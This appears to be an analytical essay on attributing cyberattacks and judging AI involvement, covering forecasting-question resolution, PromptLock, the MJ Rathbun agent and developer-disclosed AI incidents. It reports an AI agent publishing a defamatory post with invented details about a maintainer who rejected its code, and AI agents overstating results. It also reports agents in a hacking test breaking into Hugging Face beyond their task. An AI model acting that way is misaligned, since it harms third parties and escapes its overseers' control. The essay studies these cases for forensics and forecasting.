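- Blaming an invulnerable attacker makes the victim look weak or invites retaliation. This costs c if the victim is knowledgeable and C, which is at least as large, if it isn't.
- Silence also has a cost, such as public anger at the lack of a response. This is N for a knowledgeable victim and n, which is no larger, for any other.

A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker. It blames an invulnerable one only if N is greater than c, that is, if silence would cost more than a futile accusation. A victim without this knowledge has to go by v, the probability it gives to the attacker being vulnerable. Its expected payoff from blame is vg − (1 − v)C, and its payoff from silence is −n. Blame is therefore the better choice when

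v > (C − n) / (g + C).

If C is 6, g is 4 and n is 1, the victim should accuse the attacker when it is more than 50% sure that blame will hurt the attacker. If public anger raises n to 4, the threshold falls to 20%, even though the victim has learned nothing new about the attack.

Edwards and colleagues apply this to Stuxnet. Iran didn't immediately blame anyone in public, which would have been rational if it thought the attackers had nothing to fear from an accusation. They contrast this with the theft of emails from the US Democratic Party in 2016. President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work, but public pressure kept growing, which in the model's terms raised N above c, and in October his administration blamed Russia anyway.

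The examples illustrate the model but don't test it, because nobody can measure N or c directly, and almost any silence can be explained afterwards by saying that an accusation would have been too damaging. The model also leaves out deliberate false accusations and the passage of time. The victim chooses once between blame and silence, so a government that waits eight months and then speaks, as Britain did over NotPetya, doesn't strictly fit. The model can explain such a delay only if the consequences of speaking or staying silent change while the government waits. An accusation probably becomes less damaging to the government once allies agree to join in or sanctions are ready, and silence becomes more damaging when the press has already named the culprit. Neither change requires new evidence about who carried out the attack.

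## How a late attribution changes a forecast and its score

On 19 December 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a question on whether an AI-enabled cyberattack, attributed to a state actor, would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. Over the next six months 67 people made 327 forecasts. The question closed on 1 July with the crowd's probability of Yes at 4%, and resolved No the same day. For a Yes, three conditions had to hold before 1 July:

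- The attackers used AI in a substantial way, for example to find weaknesses, write phishing emails or move through a network. Credible reporting that called the attack "AI-enabled", "AI-powered" or something similar was enough.
- A qualifying source attributed the attack to a state, a state-sponsored group, or a known hacking group with suspected state ties. Qualifying sources were G20 governments, major security firms, the security divisions of large technology companies, and bodies such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.
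- The attack disrupted power, water, transport, hospitals or similar services in one of 19 listed countries. An outage of at least two hours or a loss of more than $1 million would do, but espionage alone wouldn't.

The December attack on Polish energy sites couldn't have counted, because Poland isn't one of the 19 countries.

A disruption is usually obvious at once, but the use of AI and the role of a state become public only when somebody reports them. The question's deadline applied to those reports as well as to the attack, so the No resolution could mean that there was no such attack or that nobody had published enough about one yet.

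### From the chance of an attack to the chance of a Yes

Let q be the chance that an attack of this kind happens while the question is open, and s the share of such attacks that a qualifying source attributes before the deadline. Leaving mistaken attributions aside for now,

chance of Yes = q × s.

To estimate s, suppose that the attack is equally likely to fall on any of the question's T days. Suppose also that attribution lags, counted here from the attack itself and not from its discovery, follow an exponential distribution with mean m. (This means that an attack still unattributed after a year is as likely to get an answer the next day as one that happened yesterday.) If d days remain before the deadline when the attack happens, the chance of an attribution in time is 1 − e^(−d/m). Averaging this over all values of d from 0 to T gives

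s = 1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m)).

The RAND question ran for 194 days. EuRepoC found that most attributions come within four months of an incident's start, so a median lag of 120 days is a convenient starting point. The mean of an exponential distribution is its median divided by 0.693, which makes the mean lag, m, about 173 days. An attack on the opening day would then have a 67% chance of being attributed in time. The chance falls to 41% for an attack on 1 April and 16% for one on 1 June. The average over the whole period, s, is about 40%. If one attack in five is never attributed, s drops to about 32%.

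These inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured the lag for AI-enabled state attacks on infrastructure, and there may have been too few attacks to measure it. The table shows how s changes with the median lag and the length of the question, assuming every attack is eventually attributed.

| Median lag | 194-day question | One-year question | Two-year question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 78% | 88% | 94% |
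| 60 days | 60% | 77% | 88% |
| 120 days | 40% | 58% | 77% |
| 240 days | 23% | 38% | 58% |
| 365 days | 16% | 28% | 46% |

The exponential shape doesn't matter much here. If every attribution took exactly 120 days, only attacks in the first 74 days would be attributed in time, and s would be 38%.

Other assumptions matter more. If attacks become more frequent, more of them fall near the deadline. With a rate that starts at zero and rises steadily through the 194 days, s is 29%. The calculation also assumes that the use of AI is known from the start. If a separate report has to establish it, and that report's lag has the same distribution as the attribution's but is independent of it, both reports arrive in time for only 20% of attacks. In practice one report often covers both, as when the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for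 most of an espionage campaign. Because some attacks would need two reports and others only one, the true figure would lie between 20% and 40%.

The criteria are ambiguous about earlier attacks because they don't explicitly require the attack to have happened after 19 December. If the RAND team would have accepted an attack from October that a government attributed in February, then late attributions of earlier attacks would make up for some of the attributions that arrive after the question closes. The formula assumes that only attacks after 19 December count.

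### What the No leaves open

Take a 10% chance of an attack and a 40% share attributed in time. The chance of a Yes is 4%, which happens to be the crowd's final forecast. There is also a 6% chance that the attack happens and nobody attributes it in time, and a 90% chance that it doesn't happen. A No rules out only the 4%. Of the remaining 96%, 6 points belong to an attack that happened, so the chance that there was one is still 6/96, or about 6%. In general,

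chance of an attack, given a No = q(1 − s) / (1 − qs).

Someone who gave the attack a 10% chance beforehand should therefore lower that only to about 6% after seeing the question resolve No. If s were 32%, they should lower it to 7%.

The crowd's 4% is equally hard to interpret, because very different beliefs about the world lead to the same forecast:

| Chance of an attack | Share attributed in time | Chance of Yes | Chance there was an attack, given a No |
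|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| 6.7% | 60% | 4% | 3% |
| 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 17% |
| 40% | 10% | 4% | 38% |

The last row is far-fetched, but the forecast alone doesn't rule it out. This matters because, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the crowd's estimates informed RAND's research and policy analysis. An official deciding how much to spend on protecting water plants wants to know the chance of an attack, but a well-calibrated crowd would have given the chance of an attack whose culprit was publicly named by 1 July, which is lower by an unknown factor.

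The platform did wait for late information when a question's criteria required it. Forecasting also closed on 1 July for the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the global average temperature anomaly for June 2026 be* (2026), but that question resolved on 27 July because its criteria relied on NASA data that usually comes out in the middle of the following month. The cyberattack question had no such provision. The platform's archive is now read-only, so if a government next year attributes an attack from spring 2026, the entry will still be No.

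### The cost to a forecaster who is right about the world

If a state-run AI attack had stopped a water plant in May 2026, an investigator on the case might have given the question 95%. With no report published by 1 July, the investigator's Brier score would be 0.95², or about 0.90. A forecaster at 4% who had never heard of the attack would get 0.0016. The investigator would be wrong under the question's wording, which required the report to come out by that date. But anyone using these scores to find out who understands cyberattacks would pick the wrong person.

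The average cost of this mistake is easy to work out. If the chance of a Yes is y, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of

y(1 − p)² + (1 − y)p² = y(1 − y) + (p − y)².

The best forecast is p = y, which here equals qs. Entering q instead, the chance of the attack itself, worsens the forecaster's expected score by q²(1 − s)². With s at 40%, the difference is 0.0036 when the attack has a 10% chance, which hardly anyone would notice, but 0.09 when the chance is 50% and 0.29 when it is 90%. At 90%, the expected score is 0.52, about twice as bad as the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question.

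So good forecasters learn to allow for the lag, and their forecasts depend less on attacks and more on how fast investigators publish. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the leaderboards generally used a relative Brier score, which compares each forecaster with the crowd. They therefore wouldn't necessarily reveal who had failed to allow for the lag, because a forecaster who forgets it doesn't fall in the rankings if the rest of the crowd forgets it too.

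Impatience can push forecasts in the opposite direction. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider forecasters who would rather have a good score soon than later. A Yes on a question like RAND's can come at any time, but a No comes only at the deadline. Impatient forecasters therefore give extra weight to an early Yes, and they can expect to do best by their own lights if they overstate the probability. In a simplified example with two possible dates, scored by the Brier rule, the best number to report is

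(y + kr) / (1 + kr),

where k is the chance of an early Yes and r is how much more an early score is worth than a late one. If y is 4%, half of that chance comes early and an early score is worth 50% more, the best report is just under 5%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in Metaculus data that forecasters do respond to this incentive. Slow attribution ought to weaken it, since Yes answers that might have come early come late or not at all. If no Yes can come early, k is zero and the honest forecast is best again.

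### Base rates that come out too low

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often similar questions resolved Yes in the past. For cyberattacks that rate is very low. Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck (2023) report in *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* that 30 of 31 yes-or-no questions resolved No in a Metaculus tournament that ended in June 2023. They tentatively infer that major cyber events are rare.

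That is probably true, and most of their example questions didn't require anyone to identify a culprit. But late answers may explain a few of the No resolutions. One question was about whether an outside party would discover a serious break-in to a software supply chain during 2022, and victims often take months to discover an attack. The only question that resolved Yes was whether the United States would claim that a Russian disinformation campaign had tried to influence the 2022 midterm elections. The accusation was itself the event being forecast, so there was no lag before it was publicly reported.

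Another six of the tournament's 43 questions (14%) resolved ambiguously, although Brooks and colleagues put the share at about 18%, compared with roughly 8% for other Metaculus questions. Several did so because a security company had stopped publishing the statistic they relied on. These questions are not counted in the base rate.

To see the bias, suppose a platform repeats the RAND question a hundred times, with a 10% chance of an attack each time and 40% of attacks attributed by the deadline. About ten attacks happen, but only about four questions resolve Yes. A reader who wants the rate of attacks has to divide the 4% rate of Yes answers by s, which is 0.4 here. A forecaster who wants the chance of a Yes on the next such question should use the 4% unchanged, because it already includes the effect of the lag. Multiplying by 40% again would give 1.6%, which is too low by a factor of two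 and a half.

The source of a base rate therefore matters. Incident databases such as EuRepoC's can add an attribution years later, so over time their counts move closer to the number of attacks that happened, while the resolutions of old forecasting questions don't change. There are also very few of these questions. The Metaculus question about an infrastructure disaster "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025 resolved No, as RAND's did, with the crowd forecast at 1%. Two questions are too few to establish a base rate, even without the attribution lag.

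### Datasets that favour quick answers

Researchers who test AI models as forecasters usually rely on questions that have already resolved, because waiting for new ones takes months or years. In these backtests, a model gets only information from before a past date and forecasts what happened next. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that choosing questions this way can give away the answers. One dataset of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 included one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question couldn't have resolved No until 2036, so it could be in the dataset only if the answer was Yes. At least 3.8% of that dataset had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024.

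The same selection makes good forecasts look bad. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, examined 2,018 Metaculus questions that had an answer by August 2024. Only 35 had a deadline still to come, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of Yes answers, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points, so forecasters seemed to have underestimated the chance of events more than they had. Lehmann's solution is to drop every question whose deadline hasn't passed. Paleka and colleagues similarly recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be checked at the time of the test.

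Neither rule removes the RAND question. Its deadline has passed and it has an official answer, so it would enter a dataset as an ordinary No even if the attack took place. Slow attribution therefore adds too many Nos to a dataset. Lehmann measured an error in the opposite direction, the excess of Yes answers from questions that resolve before their deadline. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, since they affect different questions and their sizes are unrelated.

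A backtest could even penalise a model for having more recent training data. If a government attributes a spring 2026 attack in 2027, the training data of a model trained after that may include the attribution. The model might then answer Yes to the RAND question, and the researchers would mark it wrong.

Several evaluations from 2026 favour, to some degree, questions that resolve quickly. *WorldReasoner* (2026) collects questions as they resolve, and most of its 345 resolved between December 2025 and February 2026. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) started from sets of about 500 questions dated October and November 2025. By 10 April 2026 only about 300 in each set had resolved, and questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms had resolved less often than questions built from regular data series. A question that stays open until somebody identifies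 a culprit would probably be among the roughly 200 left out of each set. The RAND archive also leaves questions out. It keeps only the 298 that the programme scored, out of 409 published, and includes no explanation for the other 111.

*Hindcast* (2026) addresses the surplus of Nos. Of 3,427 resolved yes-or-no markets from the prediction market Polymarket, 83% had resolved No, so a model could have done well by always answering No. The evaluation used 106 Yes and 110 No markets, all chosen from those with plenty of discussion beforehand. This balance removes the advantage of always answering No, but a market can still resolve No even though the event happened. The discussion requirement also makes obscure incidents less likely to be included, and some of these, like fast16, take the longest to explain.

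More careful resolution helps only if the evidence is already public. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions with deadlines up to the end of 2025 and resolve them in mid-January. Just over 70% resolved No. Bosse and colleagues point out that a No often rests on the absence of any report. That inference is safe for an American attack on Greenland, which everybody would hear about, but not for obscure events. On a question about additions to a US sanctions list, agents found no search results, concluded that nothing had happened, and got the answer wrong.

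An expert forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors: one false Yes, one false No, and two questions that the agents should have annulled. A check like this can catch a false No only if the fact that contradicts it has already been published. The 4% error rate would therefore be too low for a set of questions about culprits, where that fact may come out the following year.

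### When a mistaken attribution comes early

The calculations so far assume that a Yes is correct. A false Yes was possible under the RAND criteria, because one security firm's attribution was enough and did "not need to be definitive", only reasonably confident.

Even a small error rate could matter, because ordinary attacks far outnumber the kind the question covers. Suppose that 50 other attacks, mostly by criminals, disrupt infrastructure in the G20 during the 194 days. If each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being wrongly reported as both AI-enabled and state-run, the chance of a false Yes is about 1%. The total chance of a Yes then rises from 4% to 5%, and almost one Yes in five is wrong. If the chance of a wrong report is instead 1 in 1,000 per attack, about half are wrong. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a Yes on a question with a low base rate may deserve as much suspicion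 as a No.

A false Yes would badly hurt the scores of forecasters who gave 4%. It would do so quickly, because a platform can enter a Yes as soon as the report appears, while the correction may take months. A stricter standard, such as a statement by two governments, would reduce the number of false Yeses. It would also lengthen the lag and so lower s, and more questions would resolve No despite an attack.

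Events soon after the RAND question closed show the trade-off between the two errors. In July 2026 hackers targeted water systems across the United States. On 1 August ynet's *Iran suspected in cyberattack on US water systems* (2026) reported incidents in at least seven states and said officials cautioned against any definitive attribution. Within days the count was at least 12, and unnamed sources said officials suspected Iran-backed hackers, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. By 18 August Musheno's *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, called the attacks Iranian without qualification. Yet Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026) noted that federal agencies had still not attributed the campaign on 26 August, when CISA put the number of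 targeted systems at over 100.

Evidence of AI use came from a separate warning on 19 August, when the NSA, the FBI and other agencies reported that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers in the United States (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). The agencies named no culprit and thought the hackers were probably scouting and preparing for later disruption. Nobody has shown that the scripts played any part in the July attacks on water systems.

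If the RAND question had run until 1 September, a strict resolver would have entered No, because a think tank wasn't among the accepted sources and no single attack had met all three conditions. A hurried resolver could easily have reached Yes by combining separate reports, taking the disruption from the water attacks, the state involvement from federal agencies' July warning that Iran-affiliated hackers were targeting controllers from Siemens and other makers, and the AI involvement from the August warning. No single report would have supported that Yes, but it might still turn out to be true if investigators eventually connect the two campaigns. The strict resolver's No would then be misleading.

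## Judging AI authorship and autonomy from outside: PromptLock and the MJ Rathbun agent

In some incidents, unlike the July water attacks, it is clear from the start that an AI system was involved. Even then, it can be hard to find out how much of what happened was a person's decision.

Malware analysts ask which person acted. Stuxnet could do only what its programmers had written, so people were behind everything it did. With an AI agent, investigators also have to ask whether any person chose the act, and to establish autonomy they must show that nobody did. A nasty blog post by an agent looks the same whether its owner requested it or the agent wrote it unprompted. Investigators could tell the two cases apart from the owner's messages, the agent's logs and any record of approvals, but these are usually private.

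*Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) discussed how to tie an event to an AI system, its owner or its creator when the owner may have altered the system and the system may have changed itself by learning. Its case study was fictitious, but two later incidents show the problem in practice.

### PromptLock

On the morning of 26 August 2025, Anton Cherepanov of the security firm ESET found a new kind of ransomware, and ESET announced it later that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU's Work* (2025). He found it among recent uploads to VirusTotal. The program, which ESET named PromptLock, contained written instructions for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model turned these instructions into scripts that searched a computer's files and then copied or encrypted them.

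ESET didn't know who had made PromptLock. It could tell The Hacker News (2025) only that somebody in the United States had uploaded the samples on 25 August. Then researchers at New York University (NYU) got in touch. They had built the program to study what AI-run ransomware could do, and published the study as *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) on 28 August. Md Raz, the lead author, told CyberScoop (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*) that the team had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during final testing. They hadn't clearly marked it as academic work, according to iTnews (*Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*).

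It took either two or eight days to attribute PromptLock. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* reports that ESET learned the malware's origin two days after announcing it, which fits the date of the paper. ESET added the correction to its own article on 3 September, eight days after the announcement.

Accounts also differ on how wrong ESET had been. iTnews reported that ESET had taken the files for working ransomware by malicious actors, and Raz spoke of an "erroneous belief" that the prototype was in use outside the laboratory. But ESET's press release of 27 August already called PromptLock a proof of concept, and ESET (2025) reported that it hadn't seen the program in any attack. ESET's publicity was less careful than its assessment, since the release also called the threat "very real" and a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate. The release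 mentioned that the instructions included a Bitcoin address that reportedly belonged to Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto. A criminal who wanted to collect ransoms would have used his own address, so this hinted that the program wasn't ready for use, or wasn't meant for it.

The correction identified a university team as the malware's author and said it was built as a demonstration. Both the author and the intent had been unknown. The technical description hardly changed, since the paper describes the same programming languages, model and encryption method that ESET had found in the samples. ESET maintained that its findings remained valid and that this was the first known AI-powered ransomware. Whether it was the first depends on whether a prototype that, according to iTnews, didn't work outside the laboratory counts as ransomware. A forecasting question on whether a security firm would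 report AI-powered ransomware by the end of August should have resolved Yes and stayed Yes. A question on whether criminals would use AI-powered ransomware should not have resolved Yes on this evidence, though a resolver who read only the headlines could have mistakenly resolved it Yes.

Autonomy was comparatively easy to judge because the instructions were inside the program. Cherepanov could extract them, as he explained in an interview with ESET, and they were the same every time the program ran. An analyst could therefore see what people had decided, such as the order of the steps, and what they had left to the model, such as which files were worth stealing. Raz and colleagues describe the attack as running "without human involvement", by which they mean after a person has launched it. They also logged every exchange with the model in their tests, so somebody could check the claim against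 those logs.

The OECD runs a monitor that sorts AI events in the news into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. Its entry on PromptLock, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype*, classes the case as a hazard. But an AI system writes the monitor's explanations, and it labels two of the five articles listed under the entry "incident". One is a general article about ransomware. The other reports the discovery of PromptLock and appeared on 6 September, three days after ESET's correction. A forecasting question that relied on the monitor would have to specify whether the classification of the entry or of the individual articles counted.

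### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the library's code. Shambaugh closed the submission because matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to be involved in any new code. On 11 February a 1,100-word post appeared on the agent's blog, accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his "little fiefdom" out of insecurity. The post drew on his past contributions and on personal information from the web, and some of its details were invented.

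The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a computer's files, programs and online accounts. OpenClaw agents can start tasks on a timer, without a request. A text file called SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and by default the agent is allowed to rewrite it.

Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), posted the next day, called it "more than likely" that no human had told the AI to do this. Nobody claimed the agent until about 17 February, six days after the attack, when its operator posted an anonymous explanation on the agent's blog. The operator called the agent a social experiment, meant to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work. According to Shambaugh, who quotes the post at length, the operator's daily messages were mostly short, such as "respond how you want". When the agent reported the bad reaction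 to its attack, the operator's only reply was "you should act more professional".

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. But a key clause of the denial, as Shambaugh quotes it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably a mistake for "did not".

### How Shambaugh reached 75%

Shambaugh then set out three scenarios and gave each a probability:

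- The agent wrote and published the post without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it: 75%.
- The operator told the agent to attack him, or saw the attack coming and approved it: 20%.
- There was no agent, and a human wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it: 5%.

These are the victim's own judgements and not the output of a calculation, but he published the evidence for each.

The best evidence is against the third scenario. A reader showed Shambaugh how to collect the agent's public activity record from the code-hosting site GitHub. He found that the agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that the attack came 8 hours in. The agent also published long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them by hand.

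None of this is strong evidence for or against the second scenario, because an operator could send a one-line order in the eighth hour and the agent's activity would look just as regular. Writing style doesn't help much either. Shambaugh notes that the agent's posts have the usual marks of AI text, while the operator's post has spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. The posts probably had different authors, but the operator could still have ordered the attack without writing it.

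Shambaugh had to rely on behaviour and motive to choose between the first two scenarios. The agent later published an apology and attacked nobody else, which he thought inconsistent with trolling. The attack stayed online after the apology, as if nobody was looking after the blog, and there had been little reason to expect it to go viral. On the other side, the operator could have sent messages throughout the 59 hours. The operator also left the agent running for six days afterwards and may have wanted attention. Somebody launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, though Shambaugh suspects opportunists with no connection to the agent.

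Some of the evidence for autonomy is also less independent than it looks. The agent published a description of its SOUL.md that matched the operator's copy, except for several missing lines at the end. But the operator could post to the same blog, so one person may have controlled both versions. The agent also commented on GitHub that its operator didn't tell it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the attack. In the same comment, it seemed to claim that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh advised against putting much weight on the comment.

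Setting aside the third scenario leaves odds of 75 to 20, or about a 79% chance that the attack was autonomous. On Shambaugh's own figures, anyone who resolved a forecasting question about whether an AI agent had attacked somebody without instructions as Yes would still have had a one-in-four chance of being wrong. The AI Incident Database lists *Report 6871* under an entry whose title describes the post as "allegedly" published by the agent.

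Within the 75%, it is also uncertain who wrote the lines in SOUL.md that told the agent it was a "scientific programming God" and shouldn't "stand down". If the operator wrote them, the attack was a foreseeable result of carelessness. If the agent added them, much less of what happened was a person's choice. Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably in between. Some lines contain human-looking mistakes ("Your a scientific programming God!"), while others read like AI text. In a passage quoted on the discussion forum Hacker News, the operator couldn't say when the line about not standing down had appeared, but assumed that the file had gradually changed after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

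### The case for doubt

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought an OpenClaw agent could plausibly have done this alone, but noted that an owner could easily prompt one to do it while staying in full control. 404 Media said there was "no way of knowing" whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a human pretending to be one. Gizmodo thought the evidence suggested an agent that somebody had directed.

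404 Media was right about the lack of proof, but the activity data make a human impostor unlikely. Gizmodo's conclusion is harder to support because no public evidence shows that anyone told the agent to attack. Gizmodo makes a fair general point that AI companies benefit from stories in which their products seem uncannily independent, so readers should discount such stories.

A commenter on Shambaugh's blog suspected that the agent's operator was role-playing, because the attack was too different in tone from the agent's other posts. On this theory, the operator had come to identify with the character, took the rejection personally and retaliated through it. That would explain the change of tone, but so would the rejection, which gave the agent something new to respond to.

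Press reports were not reliable either. On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica reported that an AI agent had published the attack, but it withdrew the article a few days later because it contained quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. A question that accepted any established outlet's report could have resolved Yes before the article was withdrawn.

### What timing can show

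Researchers had already tried to separate human from machine decisions on Moltbook. OpenClaw agents there check the site on a regular schedule, so a post at an odd moment may mean that a person intervened. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) measures how irregularly an agent posts using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by their mean. It treats a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and a value above 1 as a sign of human intervention. An agent that posts exactly every 30 minutes scores 0. An agent with gaps of 5, 5, 5 and 105 minutes also averages 30 minutes between posts but scores about 1.4.

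*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that no human would post on the minute around the clock for a week, but argues that irregular posting doesn't show that a human is directing the account. Agents also post at irregular times because somebody mentions them, a failed request has to run again, or the laptop they run on shuts down. MJ Rathbun's attack followed the rejection of its code, so its timing would have been irregular whether or not a human ordered it.

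Posting at regular intervals doesn't prove autonomy either. If a timer started the task, nobody pressed a key at that moment, but a person may have set the task up the day before. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to create timed reminders for almost everything.

### Records that could have settled it

Shambaugh had asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of its accounts. This test can prove that somebody controls the agent, and the operator's ability to publish on its blog was similar evidence, but neither shows what the operator had told the agent to do. Shambaugh wanted the history of SOUL.md to find that out, but he got only one version of the file. He had no logs except the record of the agent's activity on GitHub.

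Earlier research on bots doesn't prepare investigators well for this. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), it mostly treats a bot as a hidden person's tool and assumes that forensic work can in principle find that person. In the MJ Rathbun case, finding the person would not have answered the main question. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that what investigators can establish about an AI system depends heavily on their access to it. Shambaugh could see only the agent's public behaviour.

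The operator's computer probably held much better evidence. For *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed an early February 2026 version of OpenClaw, gave it tasks and compared the disk before and after each one to see what OpenClaw had recorded. The table applies their findings to this case and adds the records other companies would have had.

| Record | What it could show | Who has it | Main weakness |
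|---|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | The operator's messages and the agent's actions, in order | Operator | The operator can edit them |
| Records of timed tasks | Whether a timer started the work | Operator | The operator may have set the task |
| Runtime logs | A second account of the agent's actions | Operator | OpenClaw deletes them after 24 hours |
| Old versions of SOUL.md | When the combative lines appeared | Operator | Transcripts miss edits made by hand |
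| Requests to the AI models | The text each model received | Several AI companies | Each company has only a part |
| Activity on GitHub | What the agent did in public, and when | Anyone | It leaves out private instructions |

The transcripts matter most because an investigator could use them to work backwards from the agent's publication of the attack and see whether a message from the operator, a timer or the agent's own earlier reasoning led to it. They also record the agent's changes to its files. If "Don't stand down" appeared in SOUL.md but the transcripts showed no such edit by the agent, somebody probably typed it in.

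But the operator could have altered the transcripts before handing them over. Gruber and Hilgert suggest checking them against the runtime logs, since an action in the logs but not the transcript may indicate tampering. OpenClaw deletes logs more than a day old when it starts or its logging settings change, so the logs from 11 February may well have been gone by the time the operator came forward.

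Suppose the operator had published transcripts with no order to attack. If an operator who gave such an order would convincingly remove it 30% of the time, the odds for autonomy would rise from 75:20 (79%) to 75:6 (about 93%). If the records came from the AI companies and an operator could hide an order from them only 2% of the time, the odds would be 75:0.4 (over 99%). The 30% and 2% are invented, but they show why it matters who keeps the records. In several other incidents, an AI developer's own records settled what the system had done.

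No single company could have done that here. OpenClaw keeps its data on the user's machine, with no central server between user and agent, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator also deliberately switched between models from several providers so that none of them saw everything the agent was doing. An investigator would have needed every provider's cooperation to reconstruct the agent's instructions.

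The operator's anonymity made all of this harder. The researchers who built PromptLock also came forward, but under their own names, with a university's backing and a paper that anyone could compare with ESET's samples. MJ Rathbun's operator, being anonymous, risked little by lying. One reader on Hacker News objected that someone who stays anonymous hasn't really come forward. A forecasting question about whether the operator would claim the agent within a week would have resolved Yes, but the same post wouldn't have been enough for a question that required a name.

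Even complete and honest records might not have produced a clear answer. Many AI companies release only summaries of a model's reasoning, which may leave out what influenced it, and running the same instructions again can lead to different actions. Investigators could also disagree about how to classify an action. Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it initiated itself, and those nobody can classify. The operator said that when the agent reported a comment on its work, the usual answer was "you respond, dont ask me". If that was the last message before the attack, one investigator could decide that the agent derived the post from an ambiguous instruction, and another could decide from the same transcript that the agent initiated it.

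## When the AI developer holds the logs: incidents disclosed in 2025 and 2026

MJ Rathbun's operator never published the agent's transcripts, and nobody else had a complete set. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers usually has complete transcripts. In the year from November 2025, developers used such records to explain a series of incidents, sometimes within a day of starting to look, though some of the incidents were months old by then.

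### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its model Claude and spent about ten days investigating. On 13 November it announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each intrusion.

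The public heard about the campaign, its alleged sponsor and the AI's role from one company on the same day, two months after the detection. Anthropic based the percentage on the pace, volume and pattern of requests to Claude, so it measures the share of the work the AI did. Suppose a campaign involved 5,000 requests and six human decisions. People would account for about 0.1% of the actions, but their decisions may have included choosing the victim and approving the theft. A forecasting question on whether AI "mostly" ran the campaign could resolve Yes if it counted work and No if it counted important decisions.

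Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers had targeted them. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he didn't believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else. Tentler's doubt looks dated, since OpenAI's models broke into a real company the following July without anyone directing them to it. Beaumont's objection still holds, because nobody outside Anthropic can recompute the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic also reported that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes made up login details, so people had to check its results, and a count of requests gives little weight to that checking.

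Logs are weaker evidence of who the operators were, because users can lie in what they type and disguise their connection data. Anthropic expressed high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the group, but published little that a reader could use to test this.

### What Hugging Face knew before OpenAI came forward

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out an entire intrusion into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how much a victim can learn from its own records. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and used AI tools to reconstruct the timeline in hours. It knew what the agents had reached, and it thought their software was built on a tool for security research.

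It didn't know who was behind the agents or which model they ran on. The model could have been a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight one, whose files anyone can download and run. It assumed there was an attacker and reported the incident to law enforcement.

The technical report that OpenAI later published fills in the other side:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
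| 27 June | OpenAI's responders trace odd network activity to a test of hacking ability, and the test continues |
| 11–13 July | Agents taking the test break into Hugging Face |
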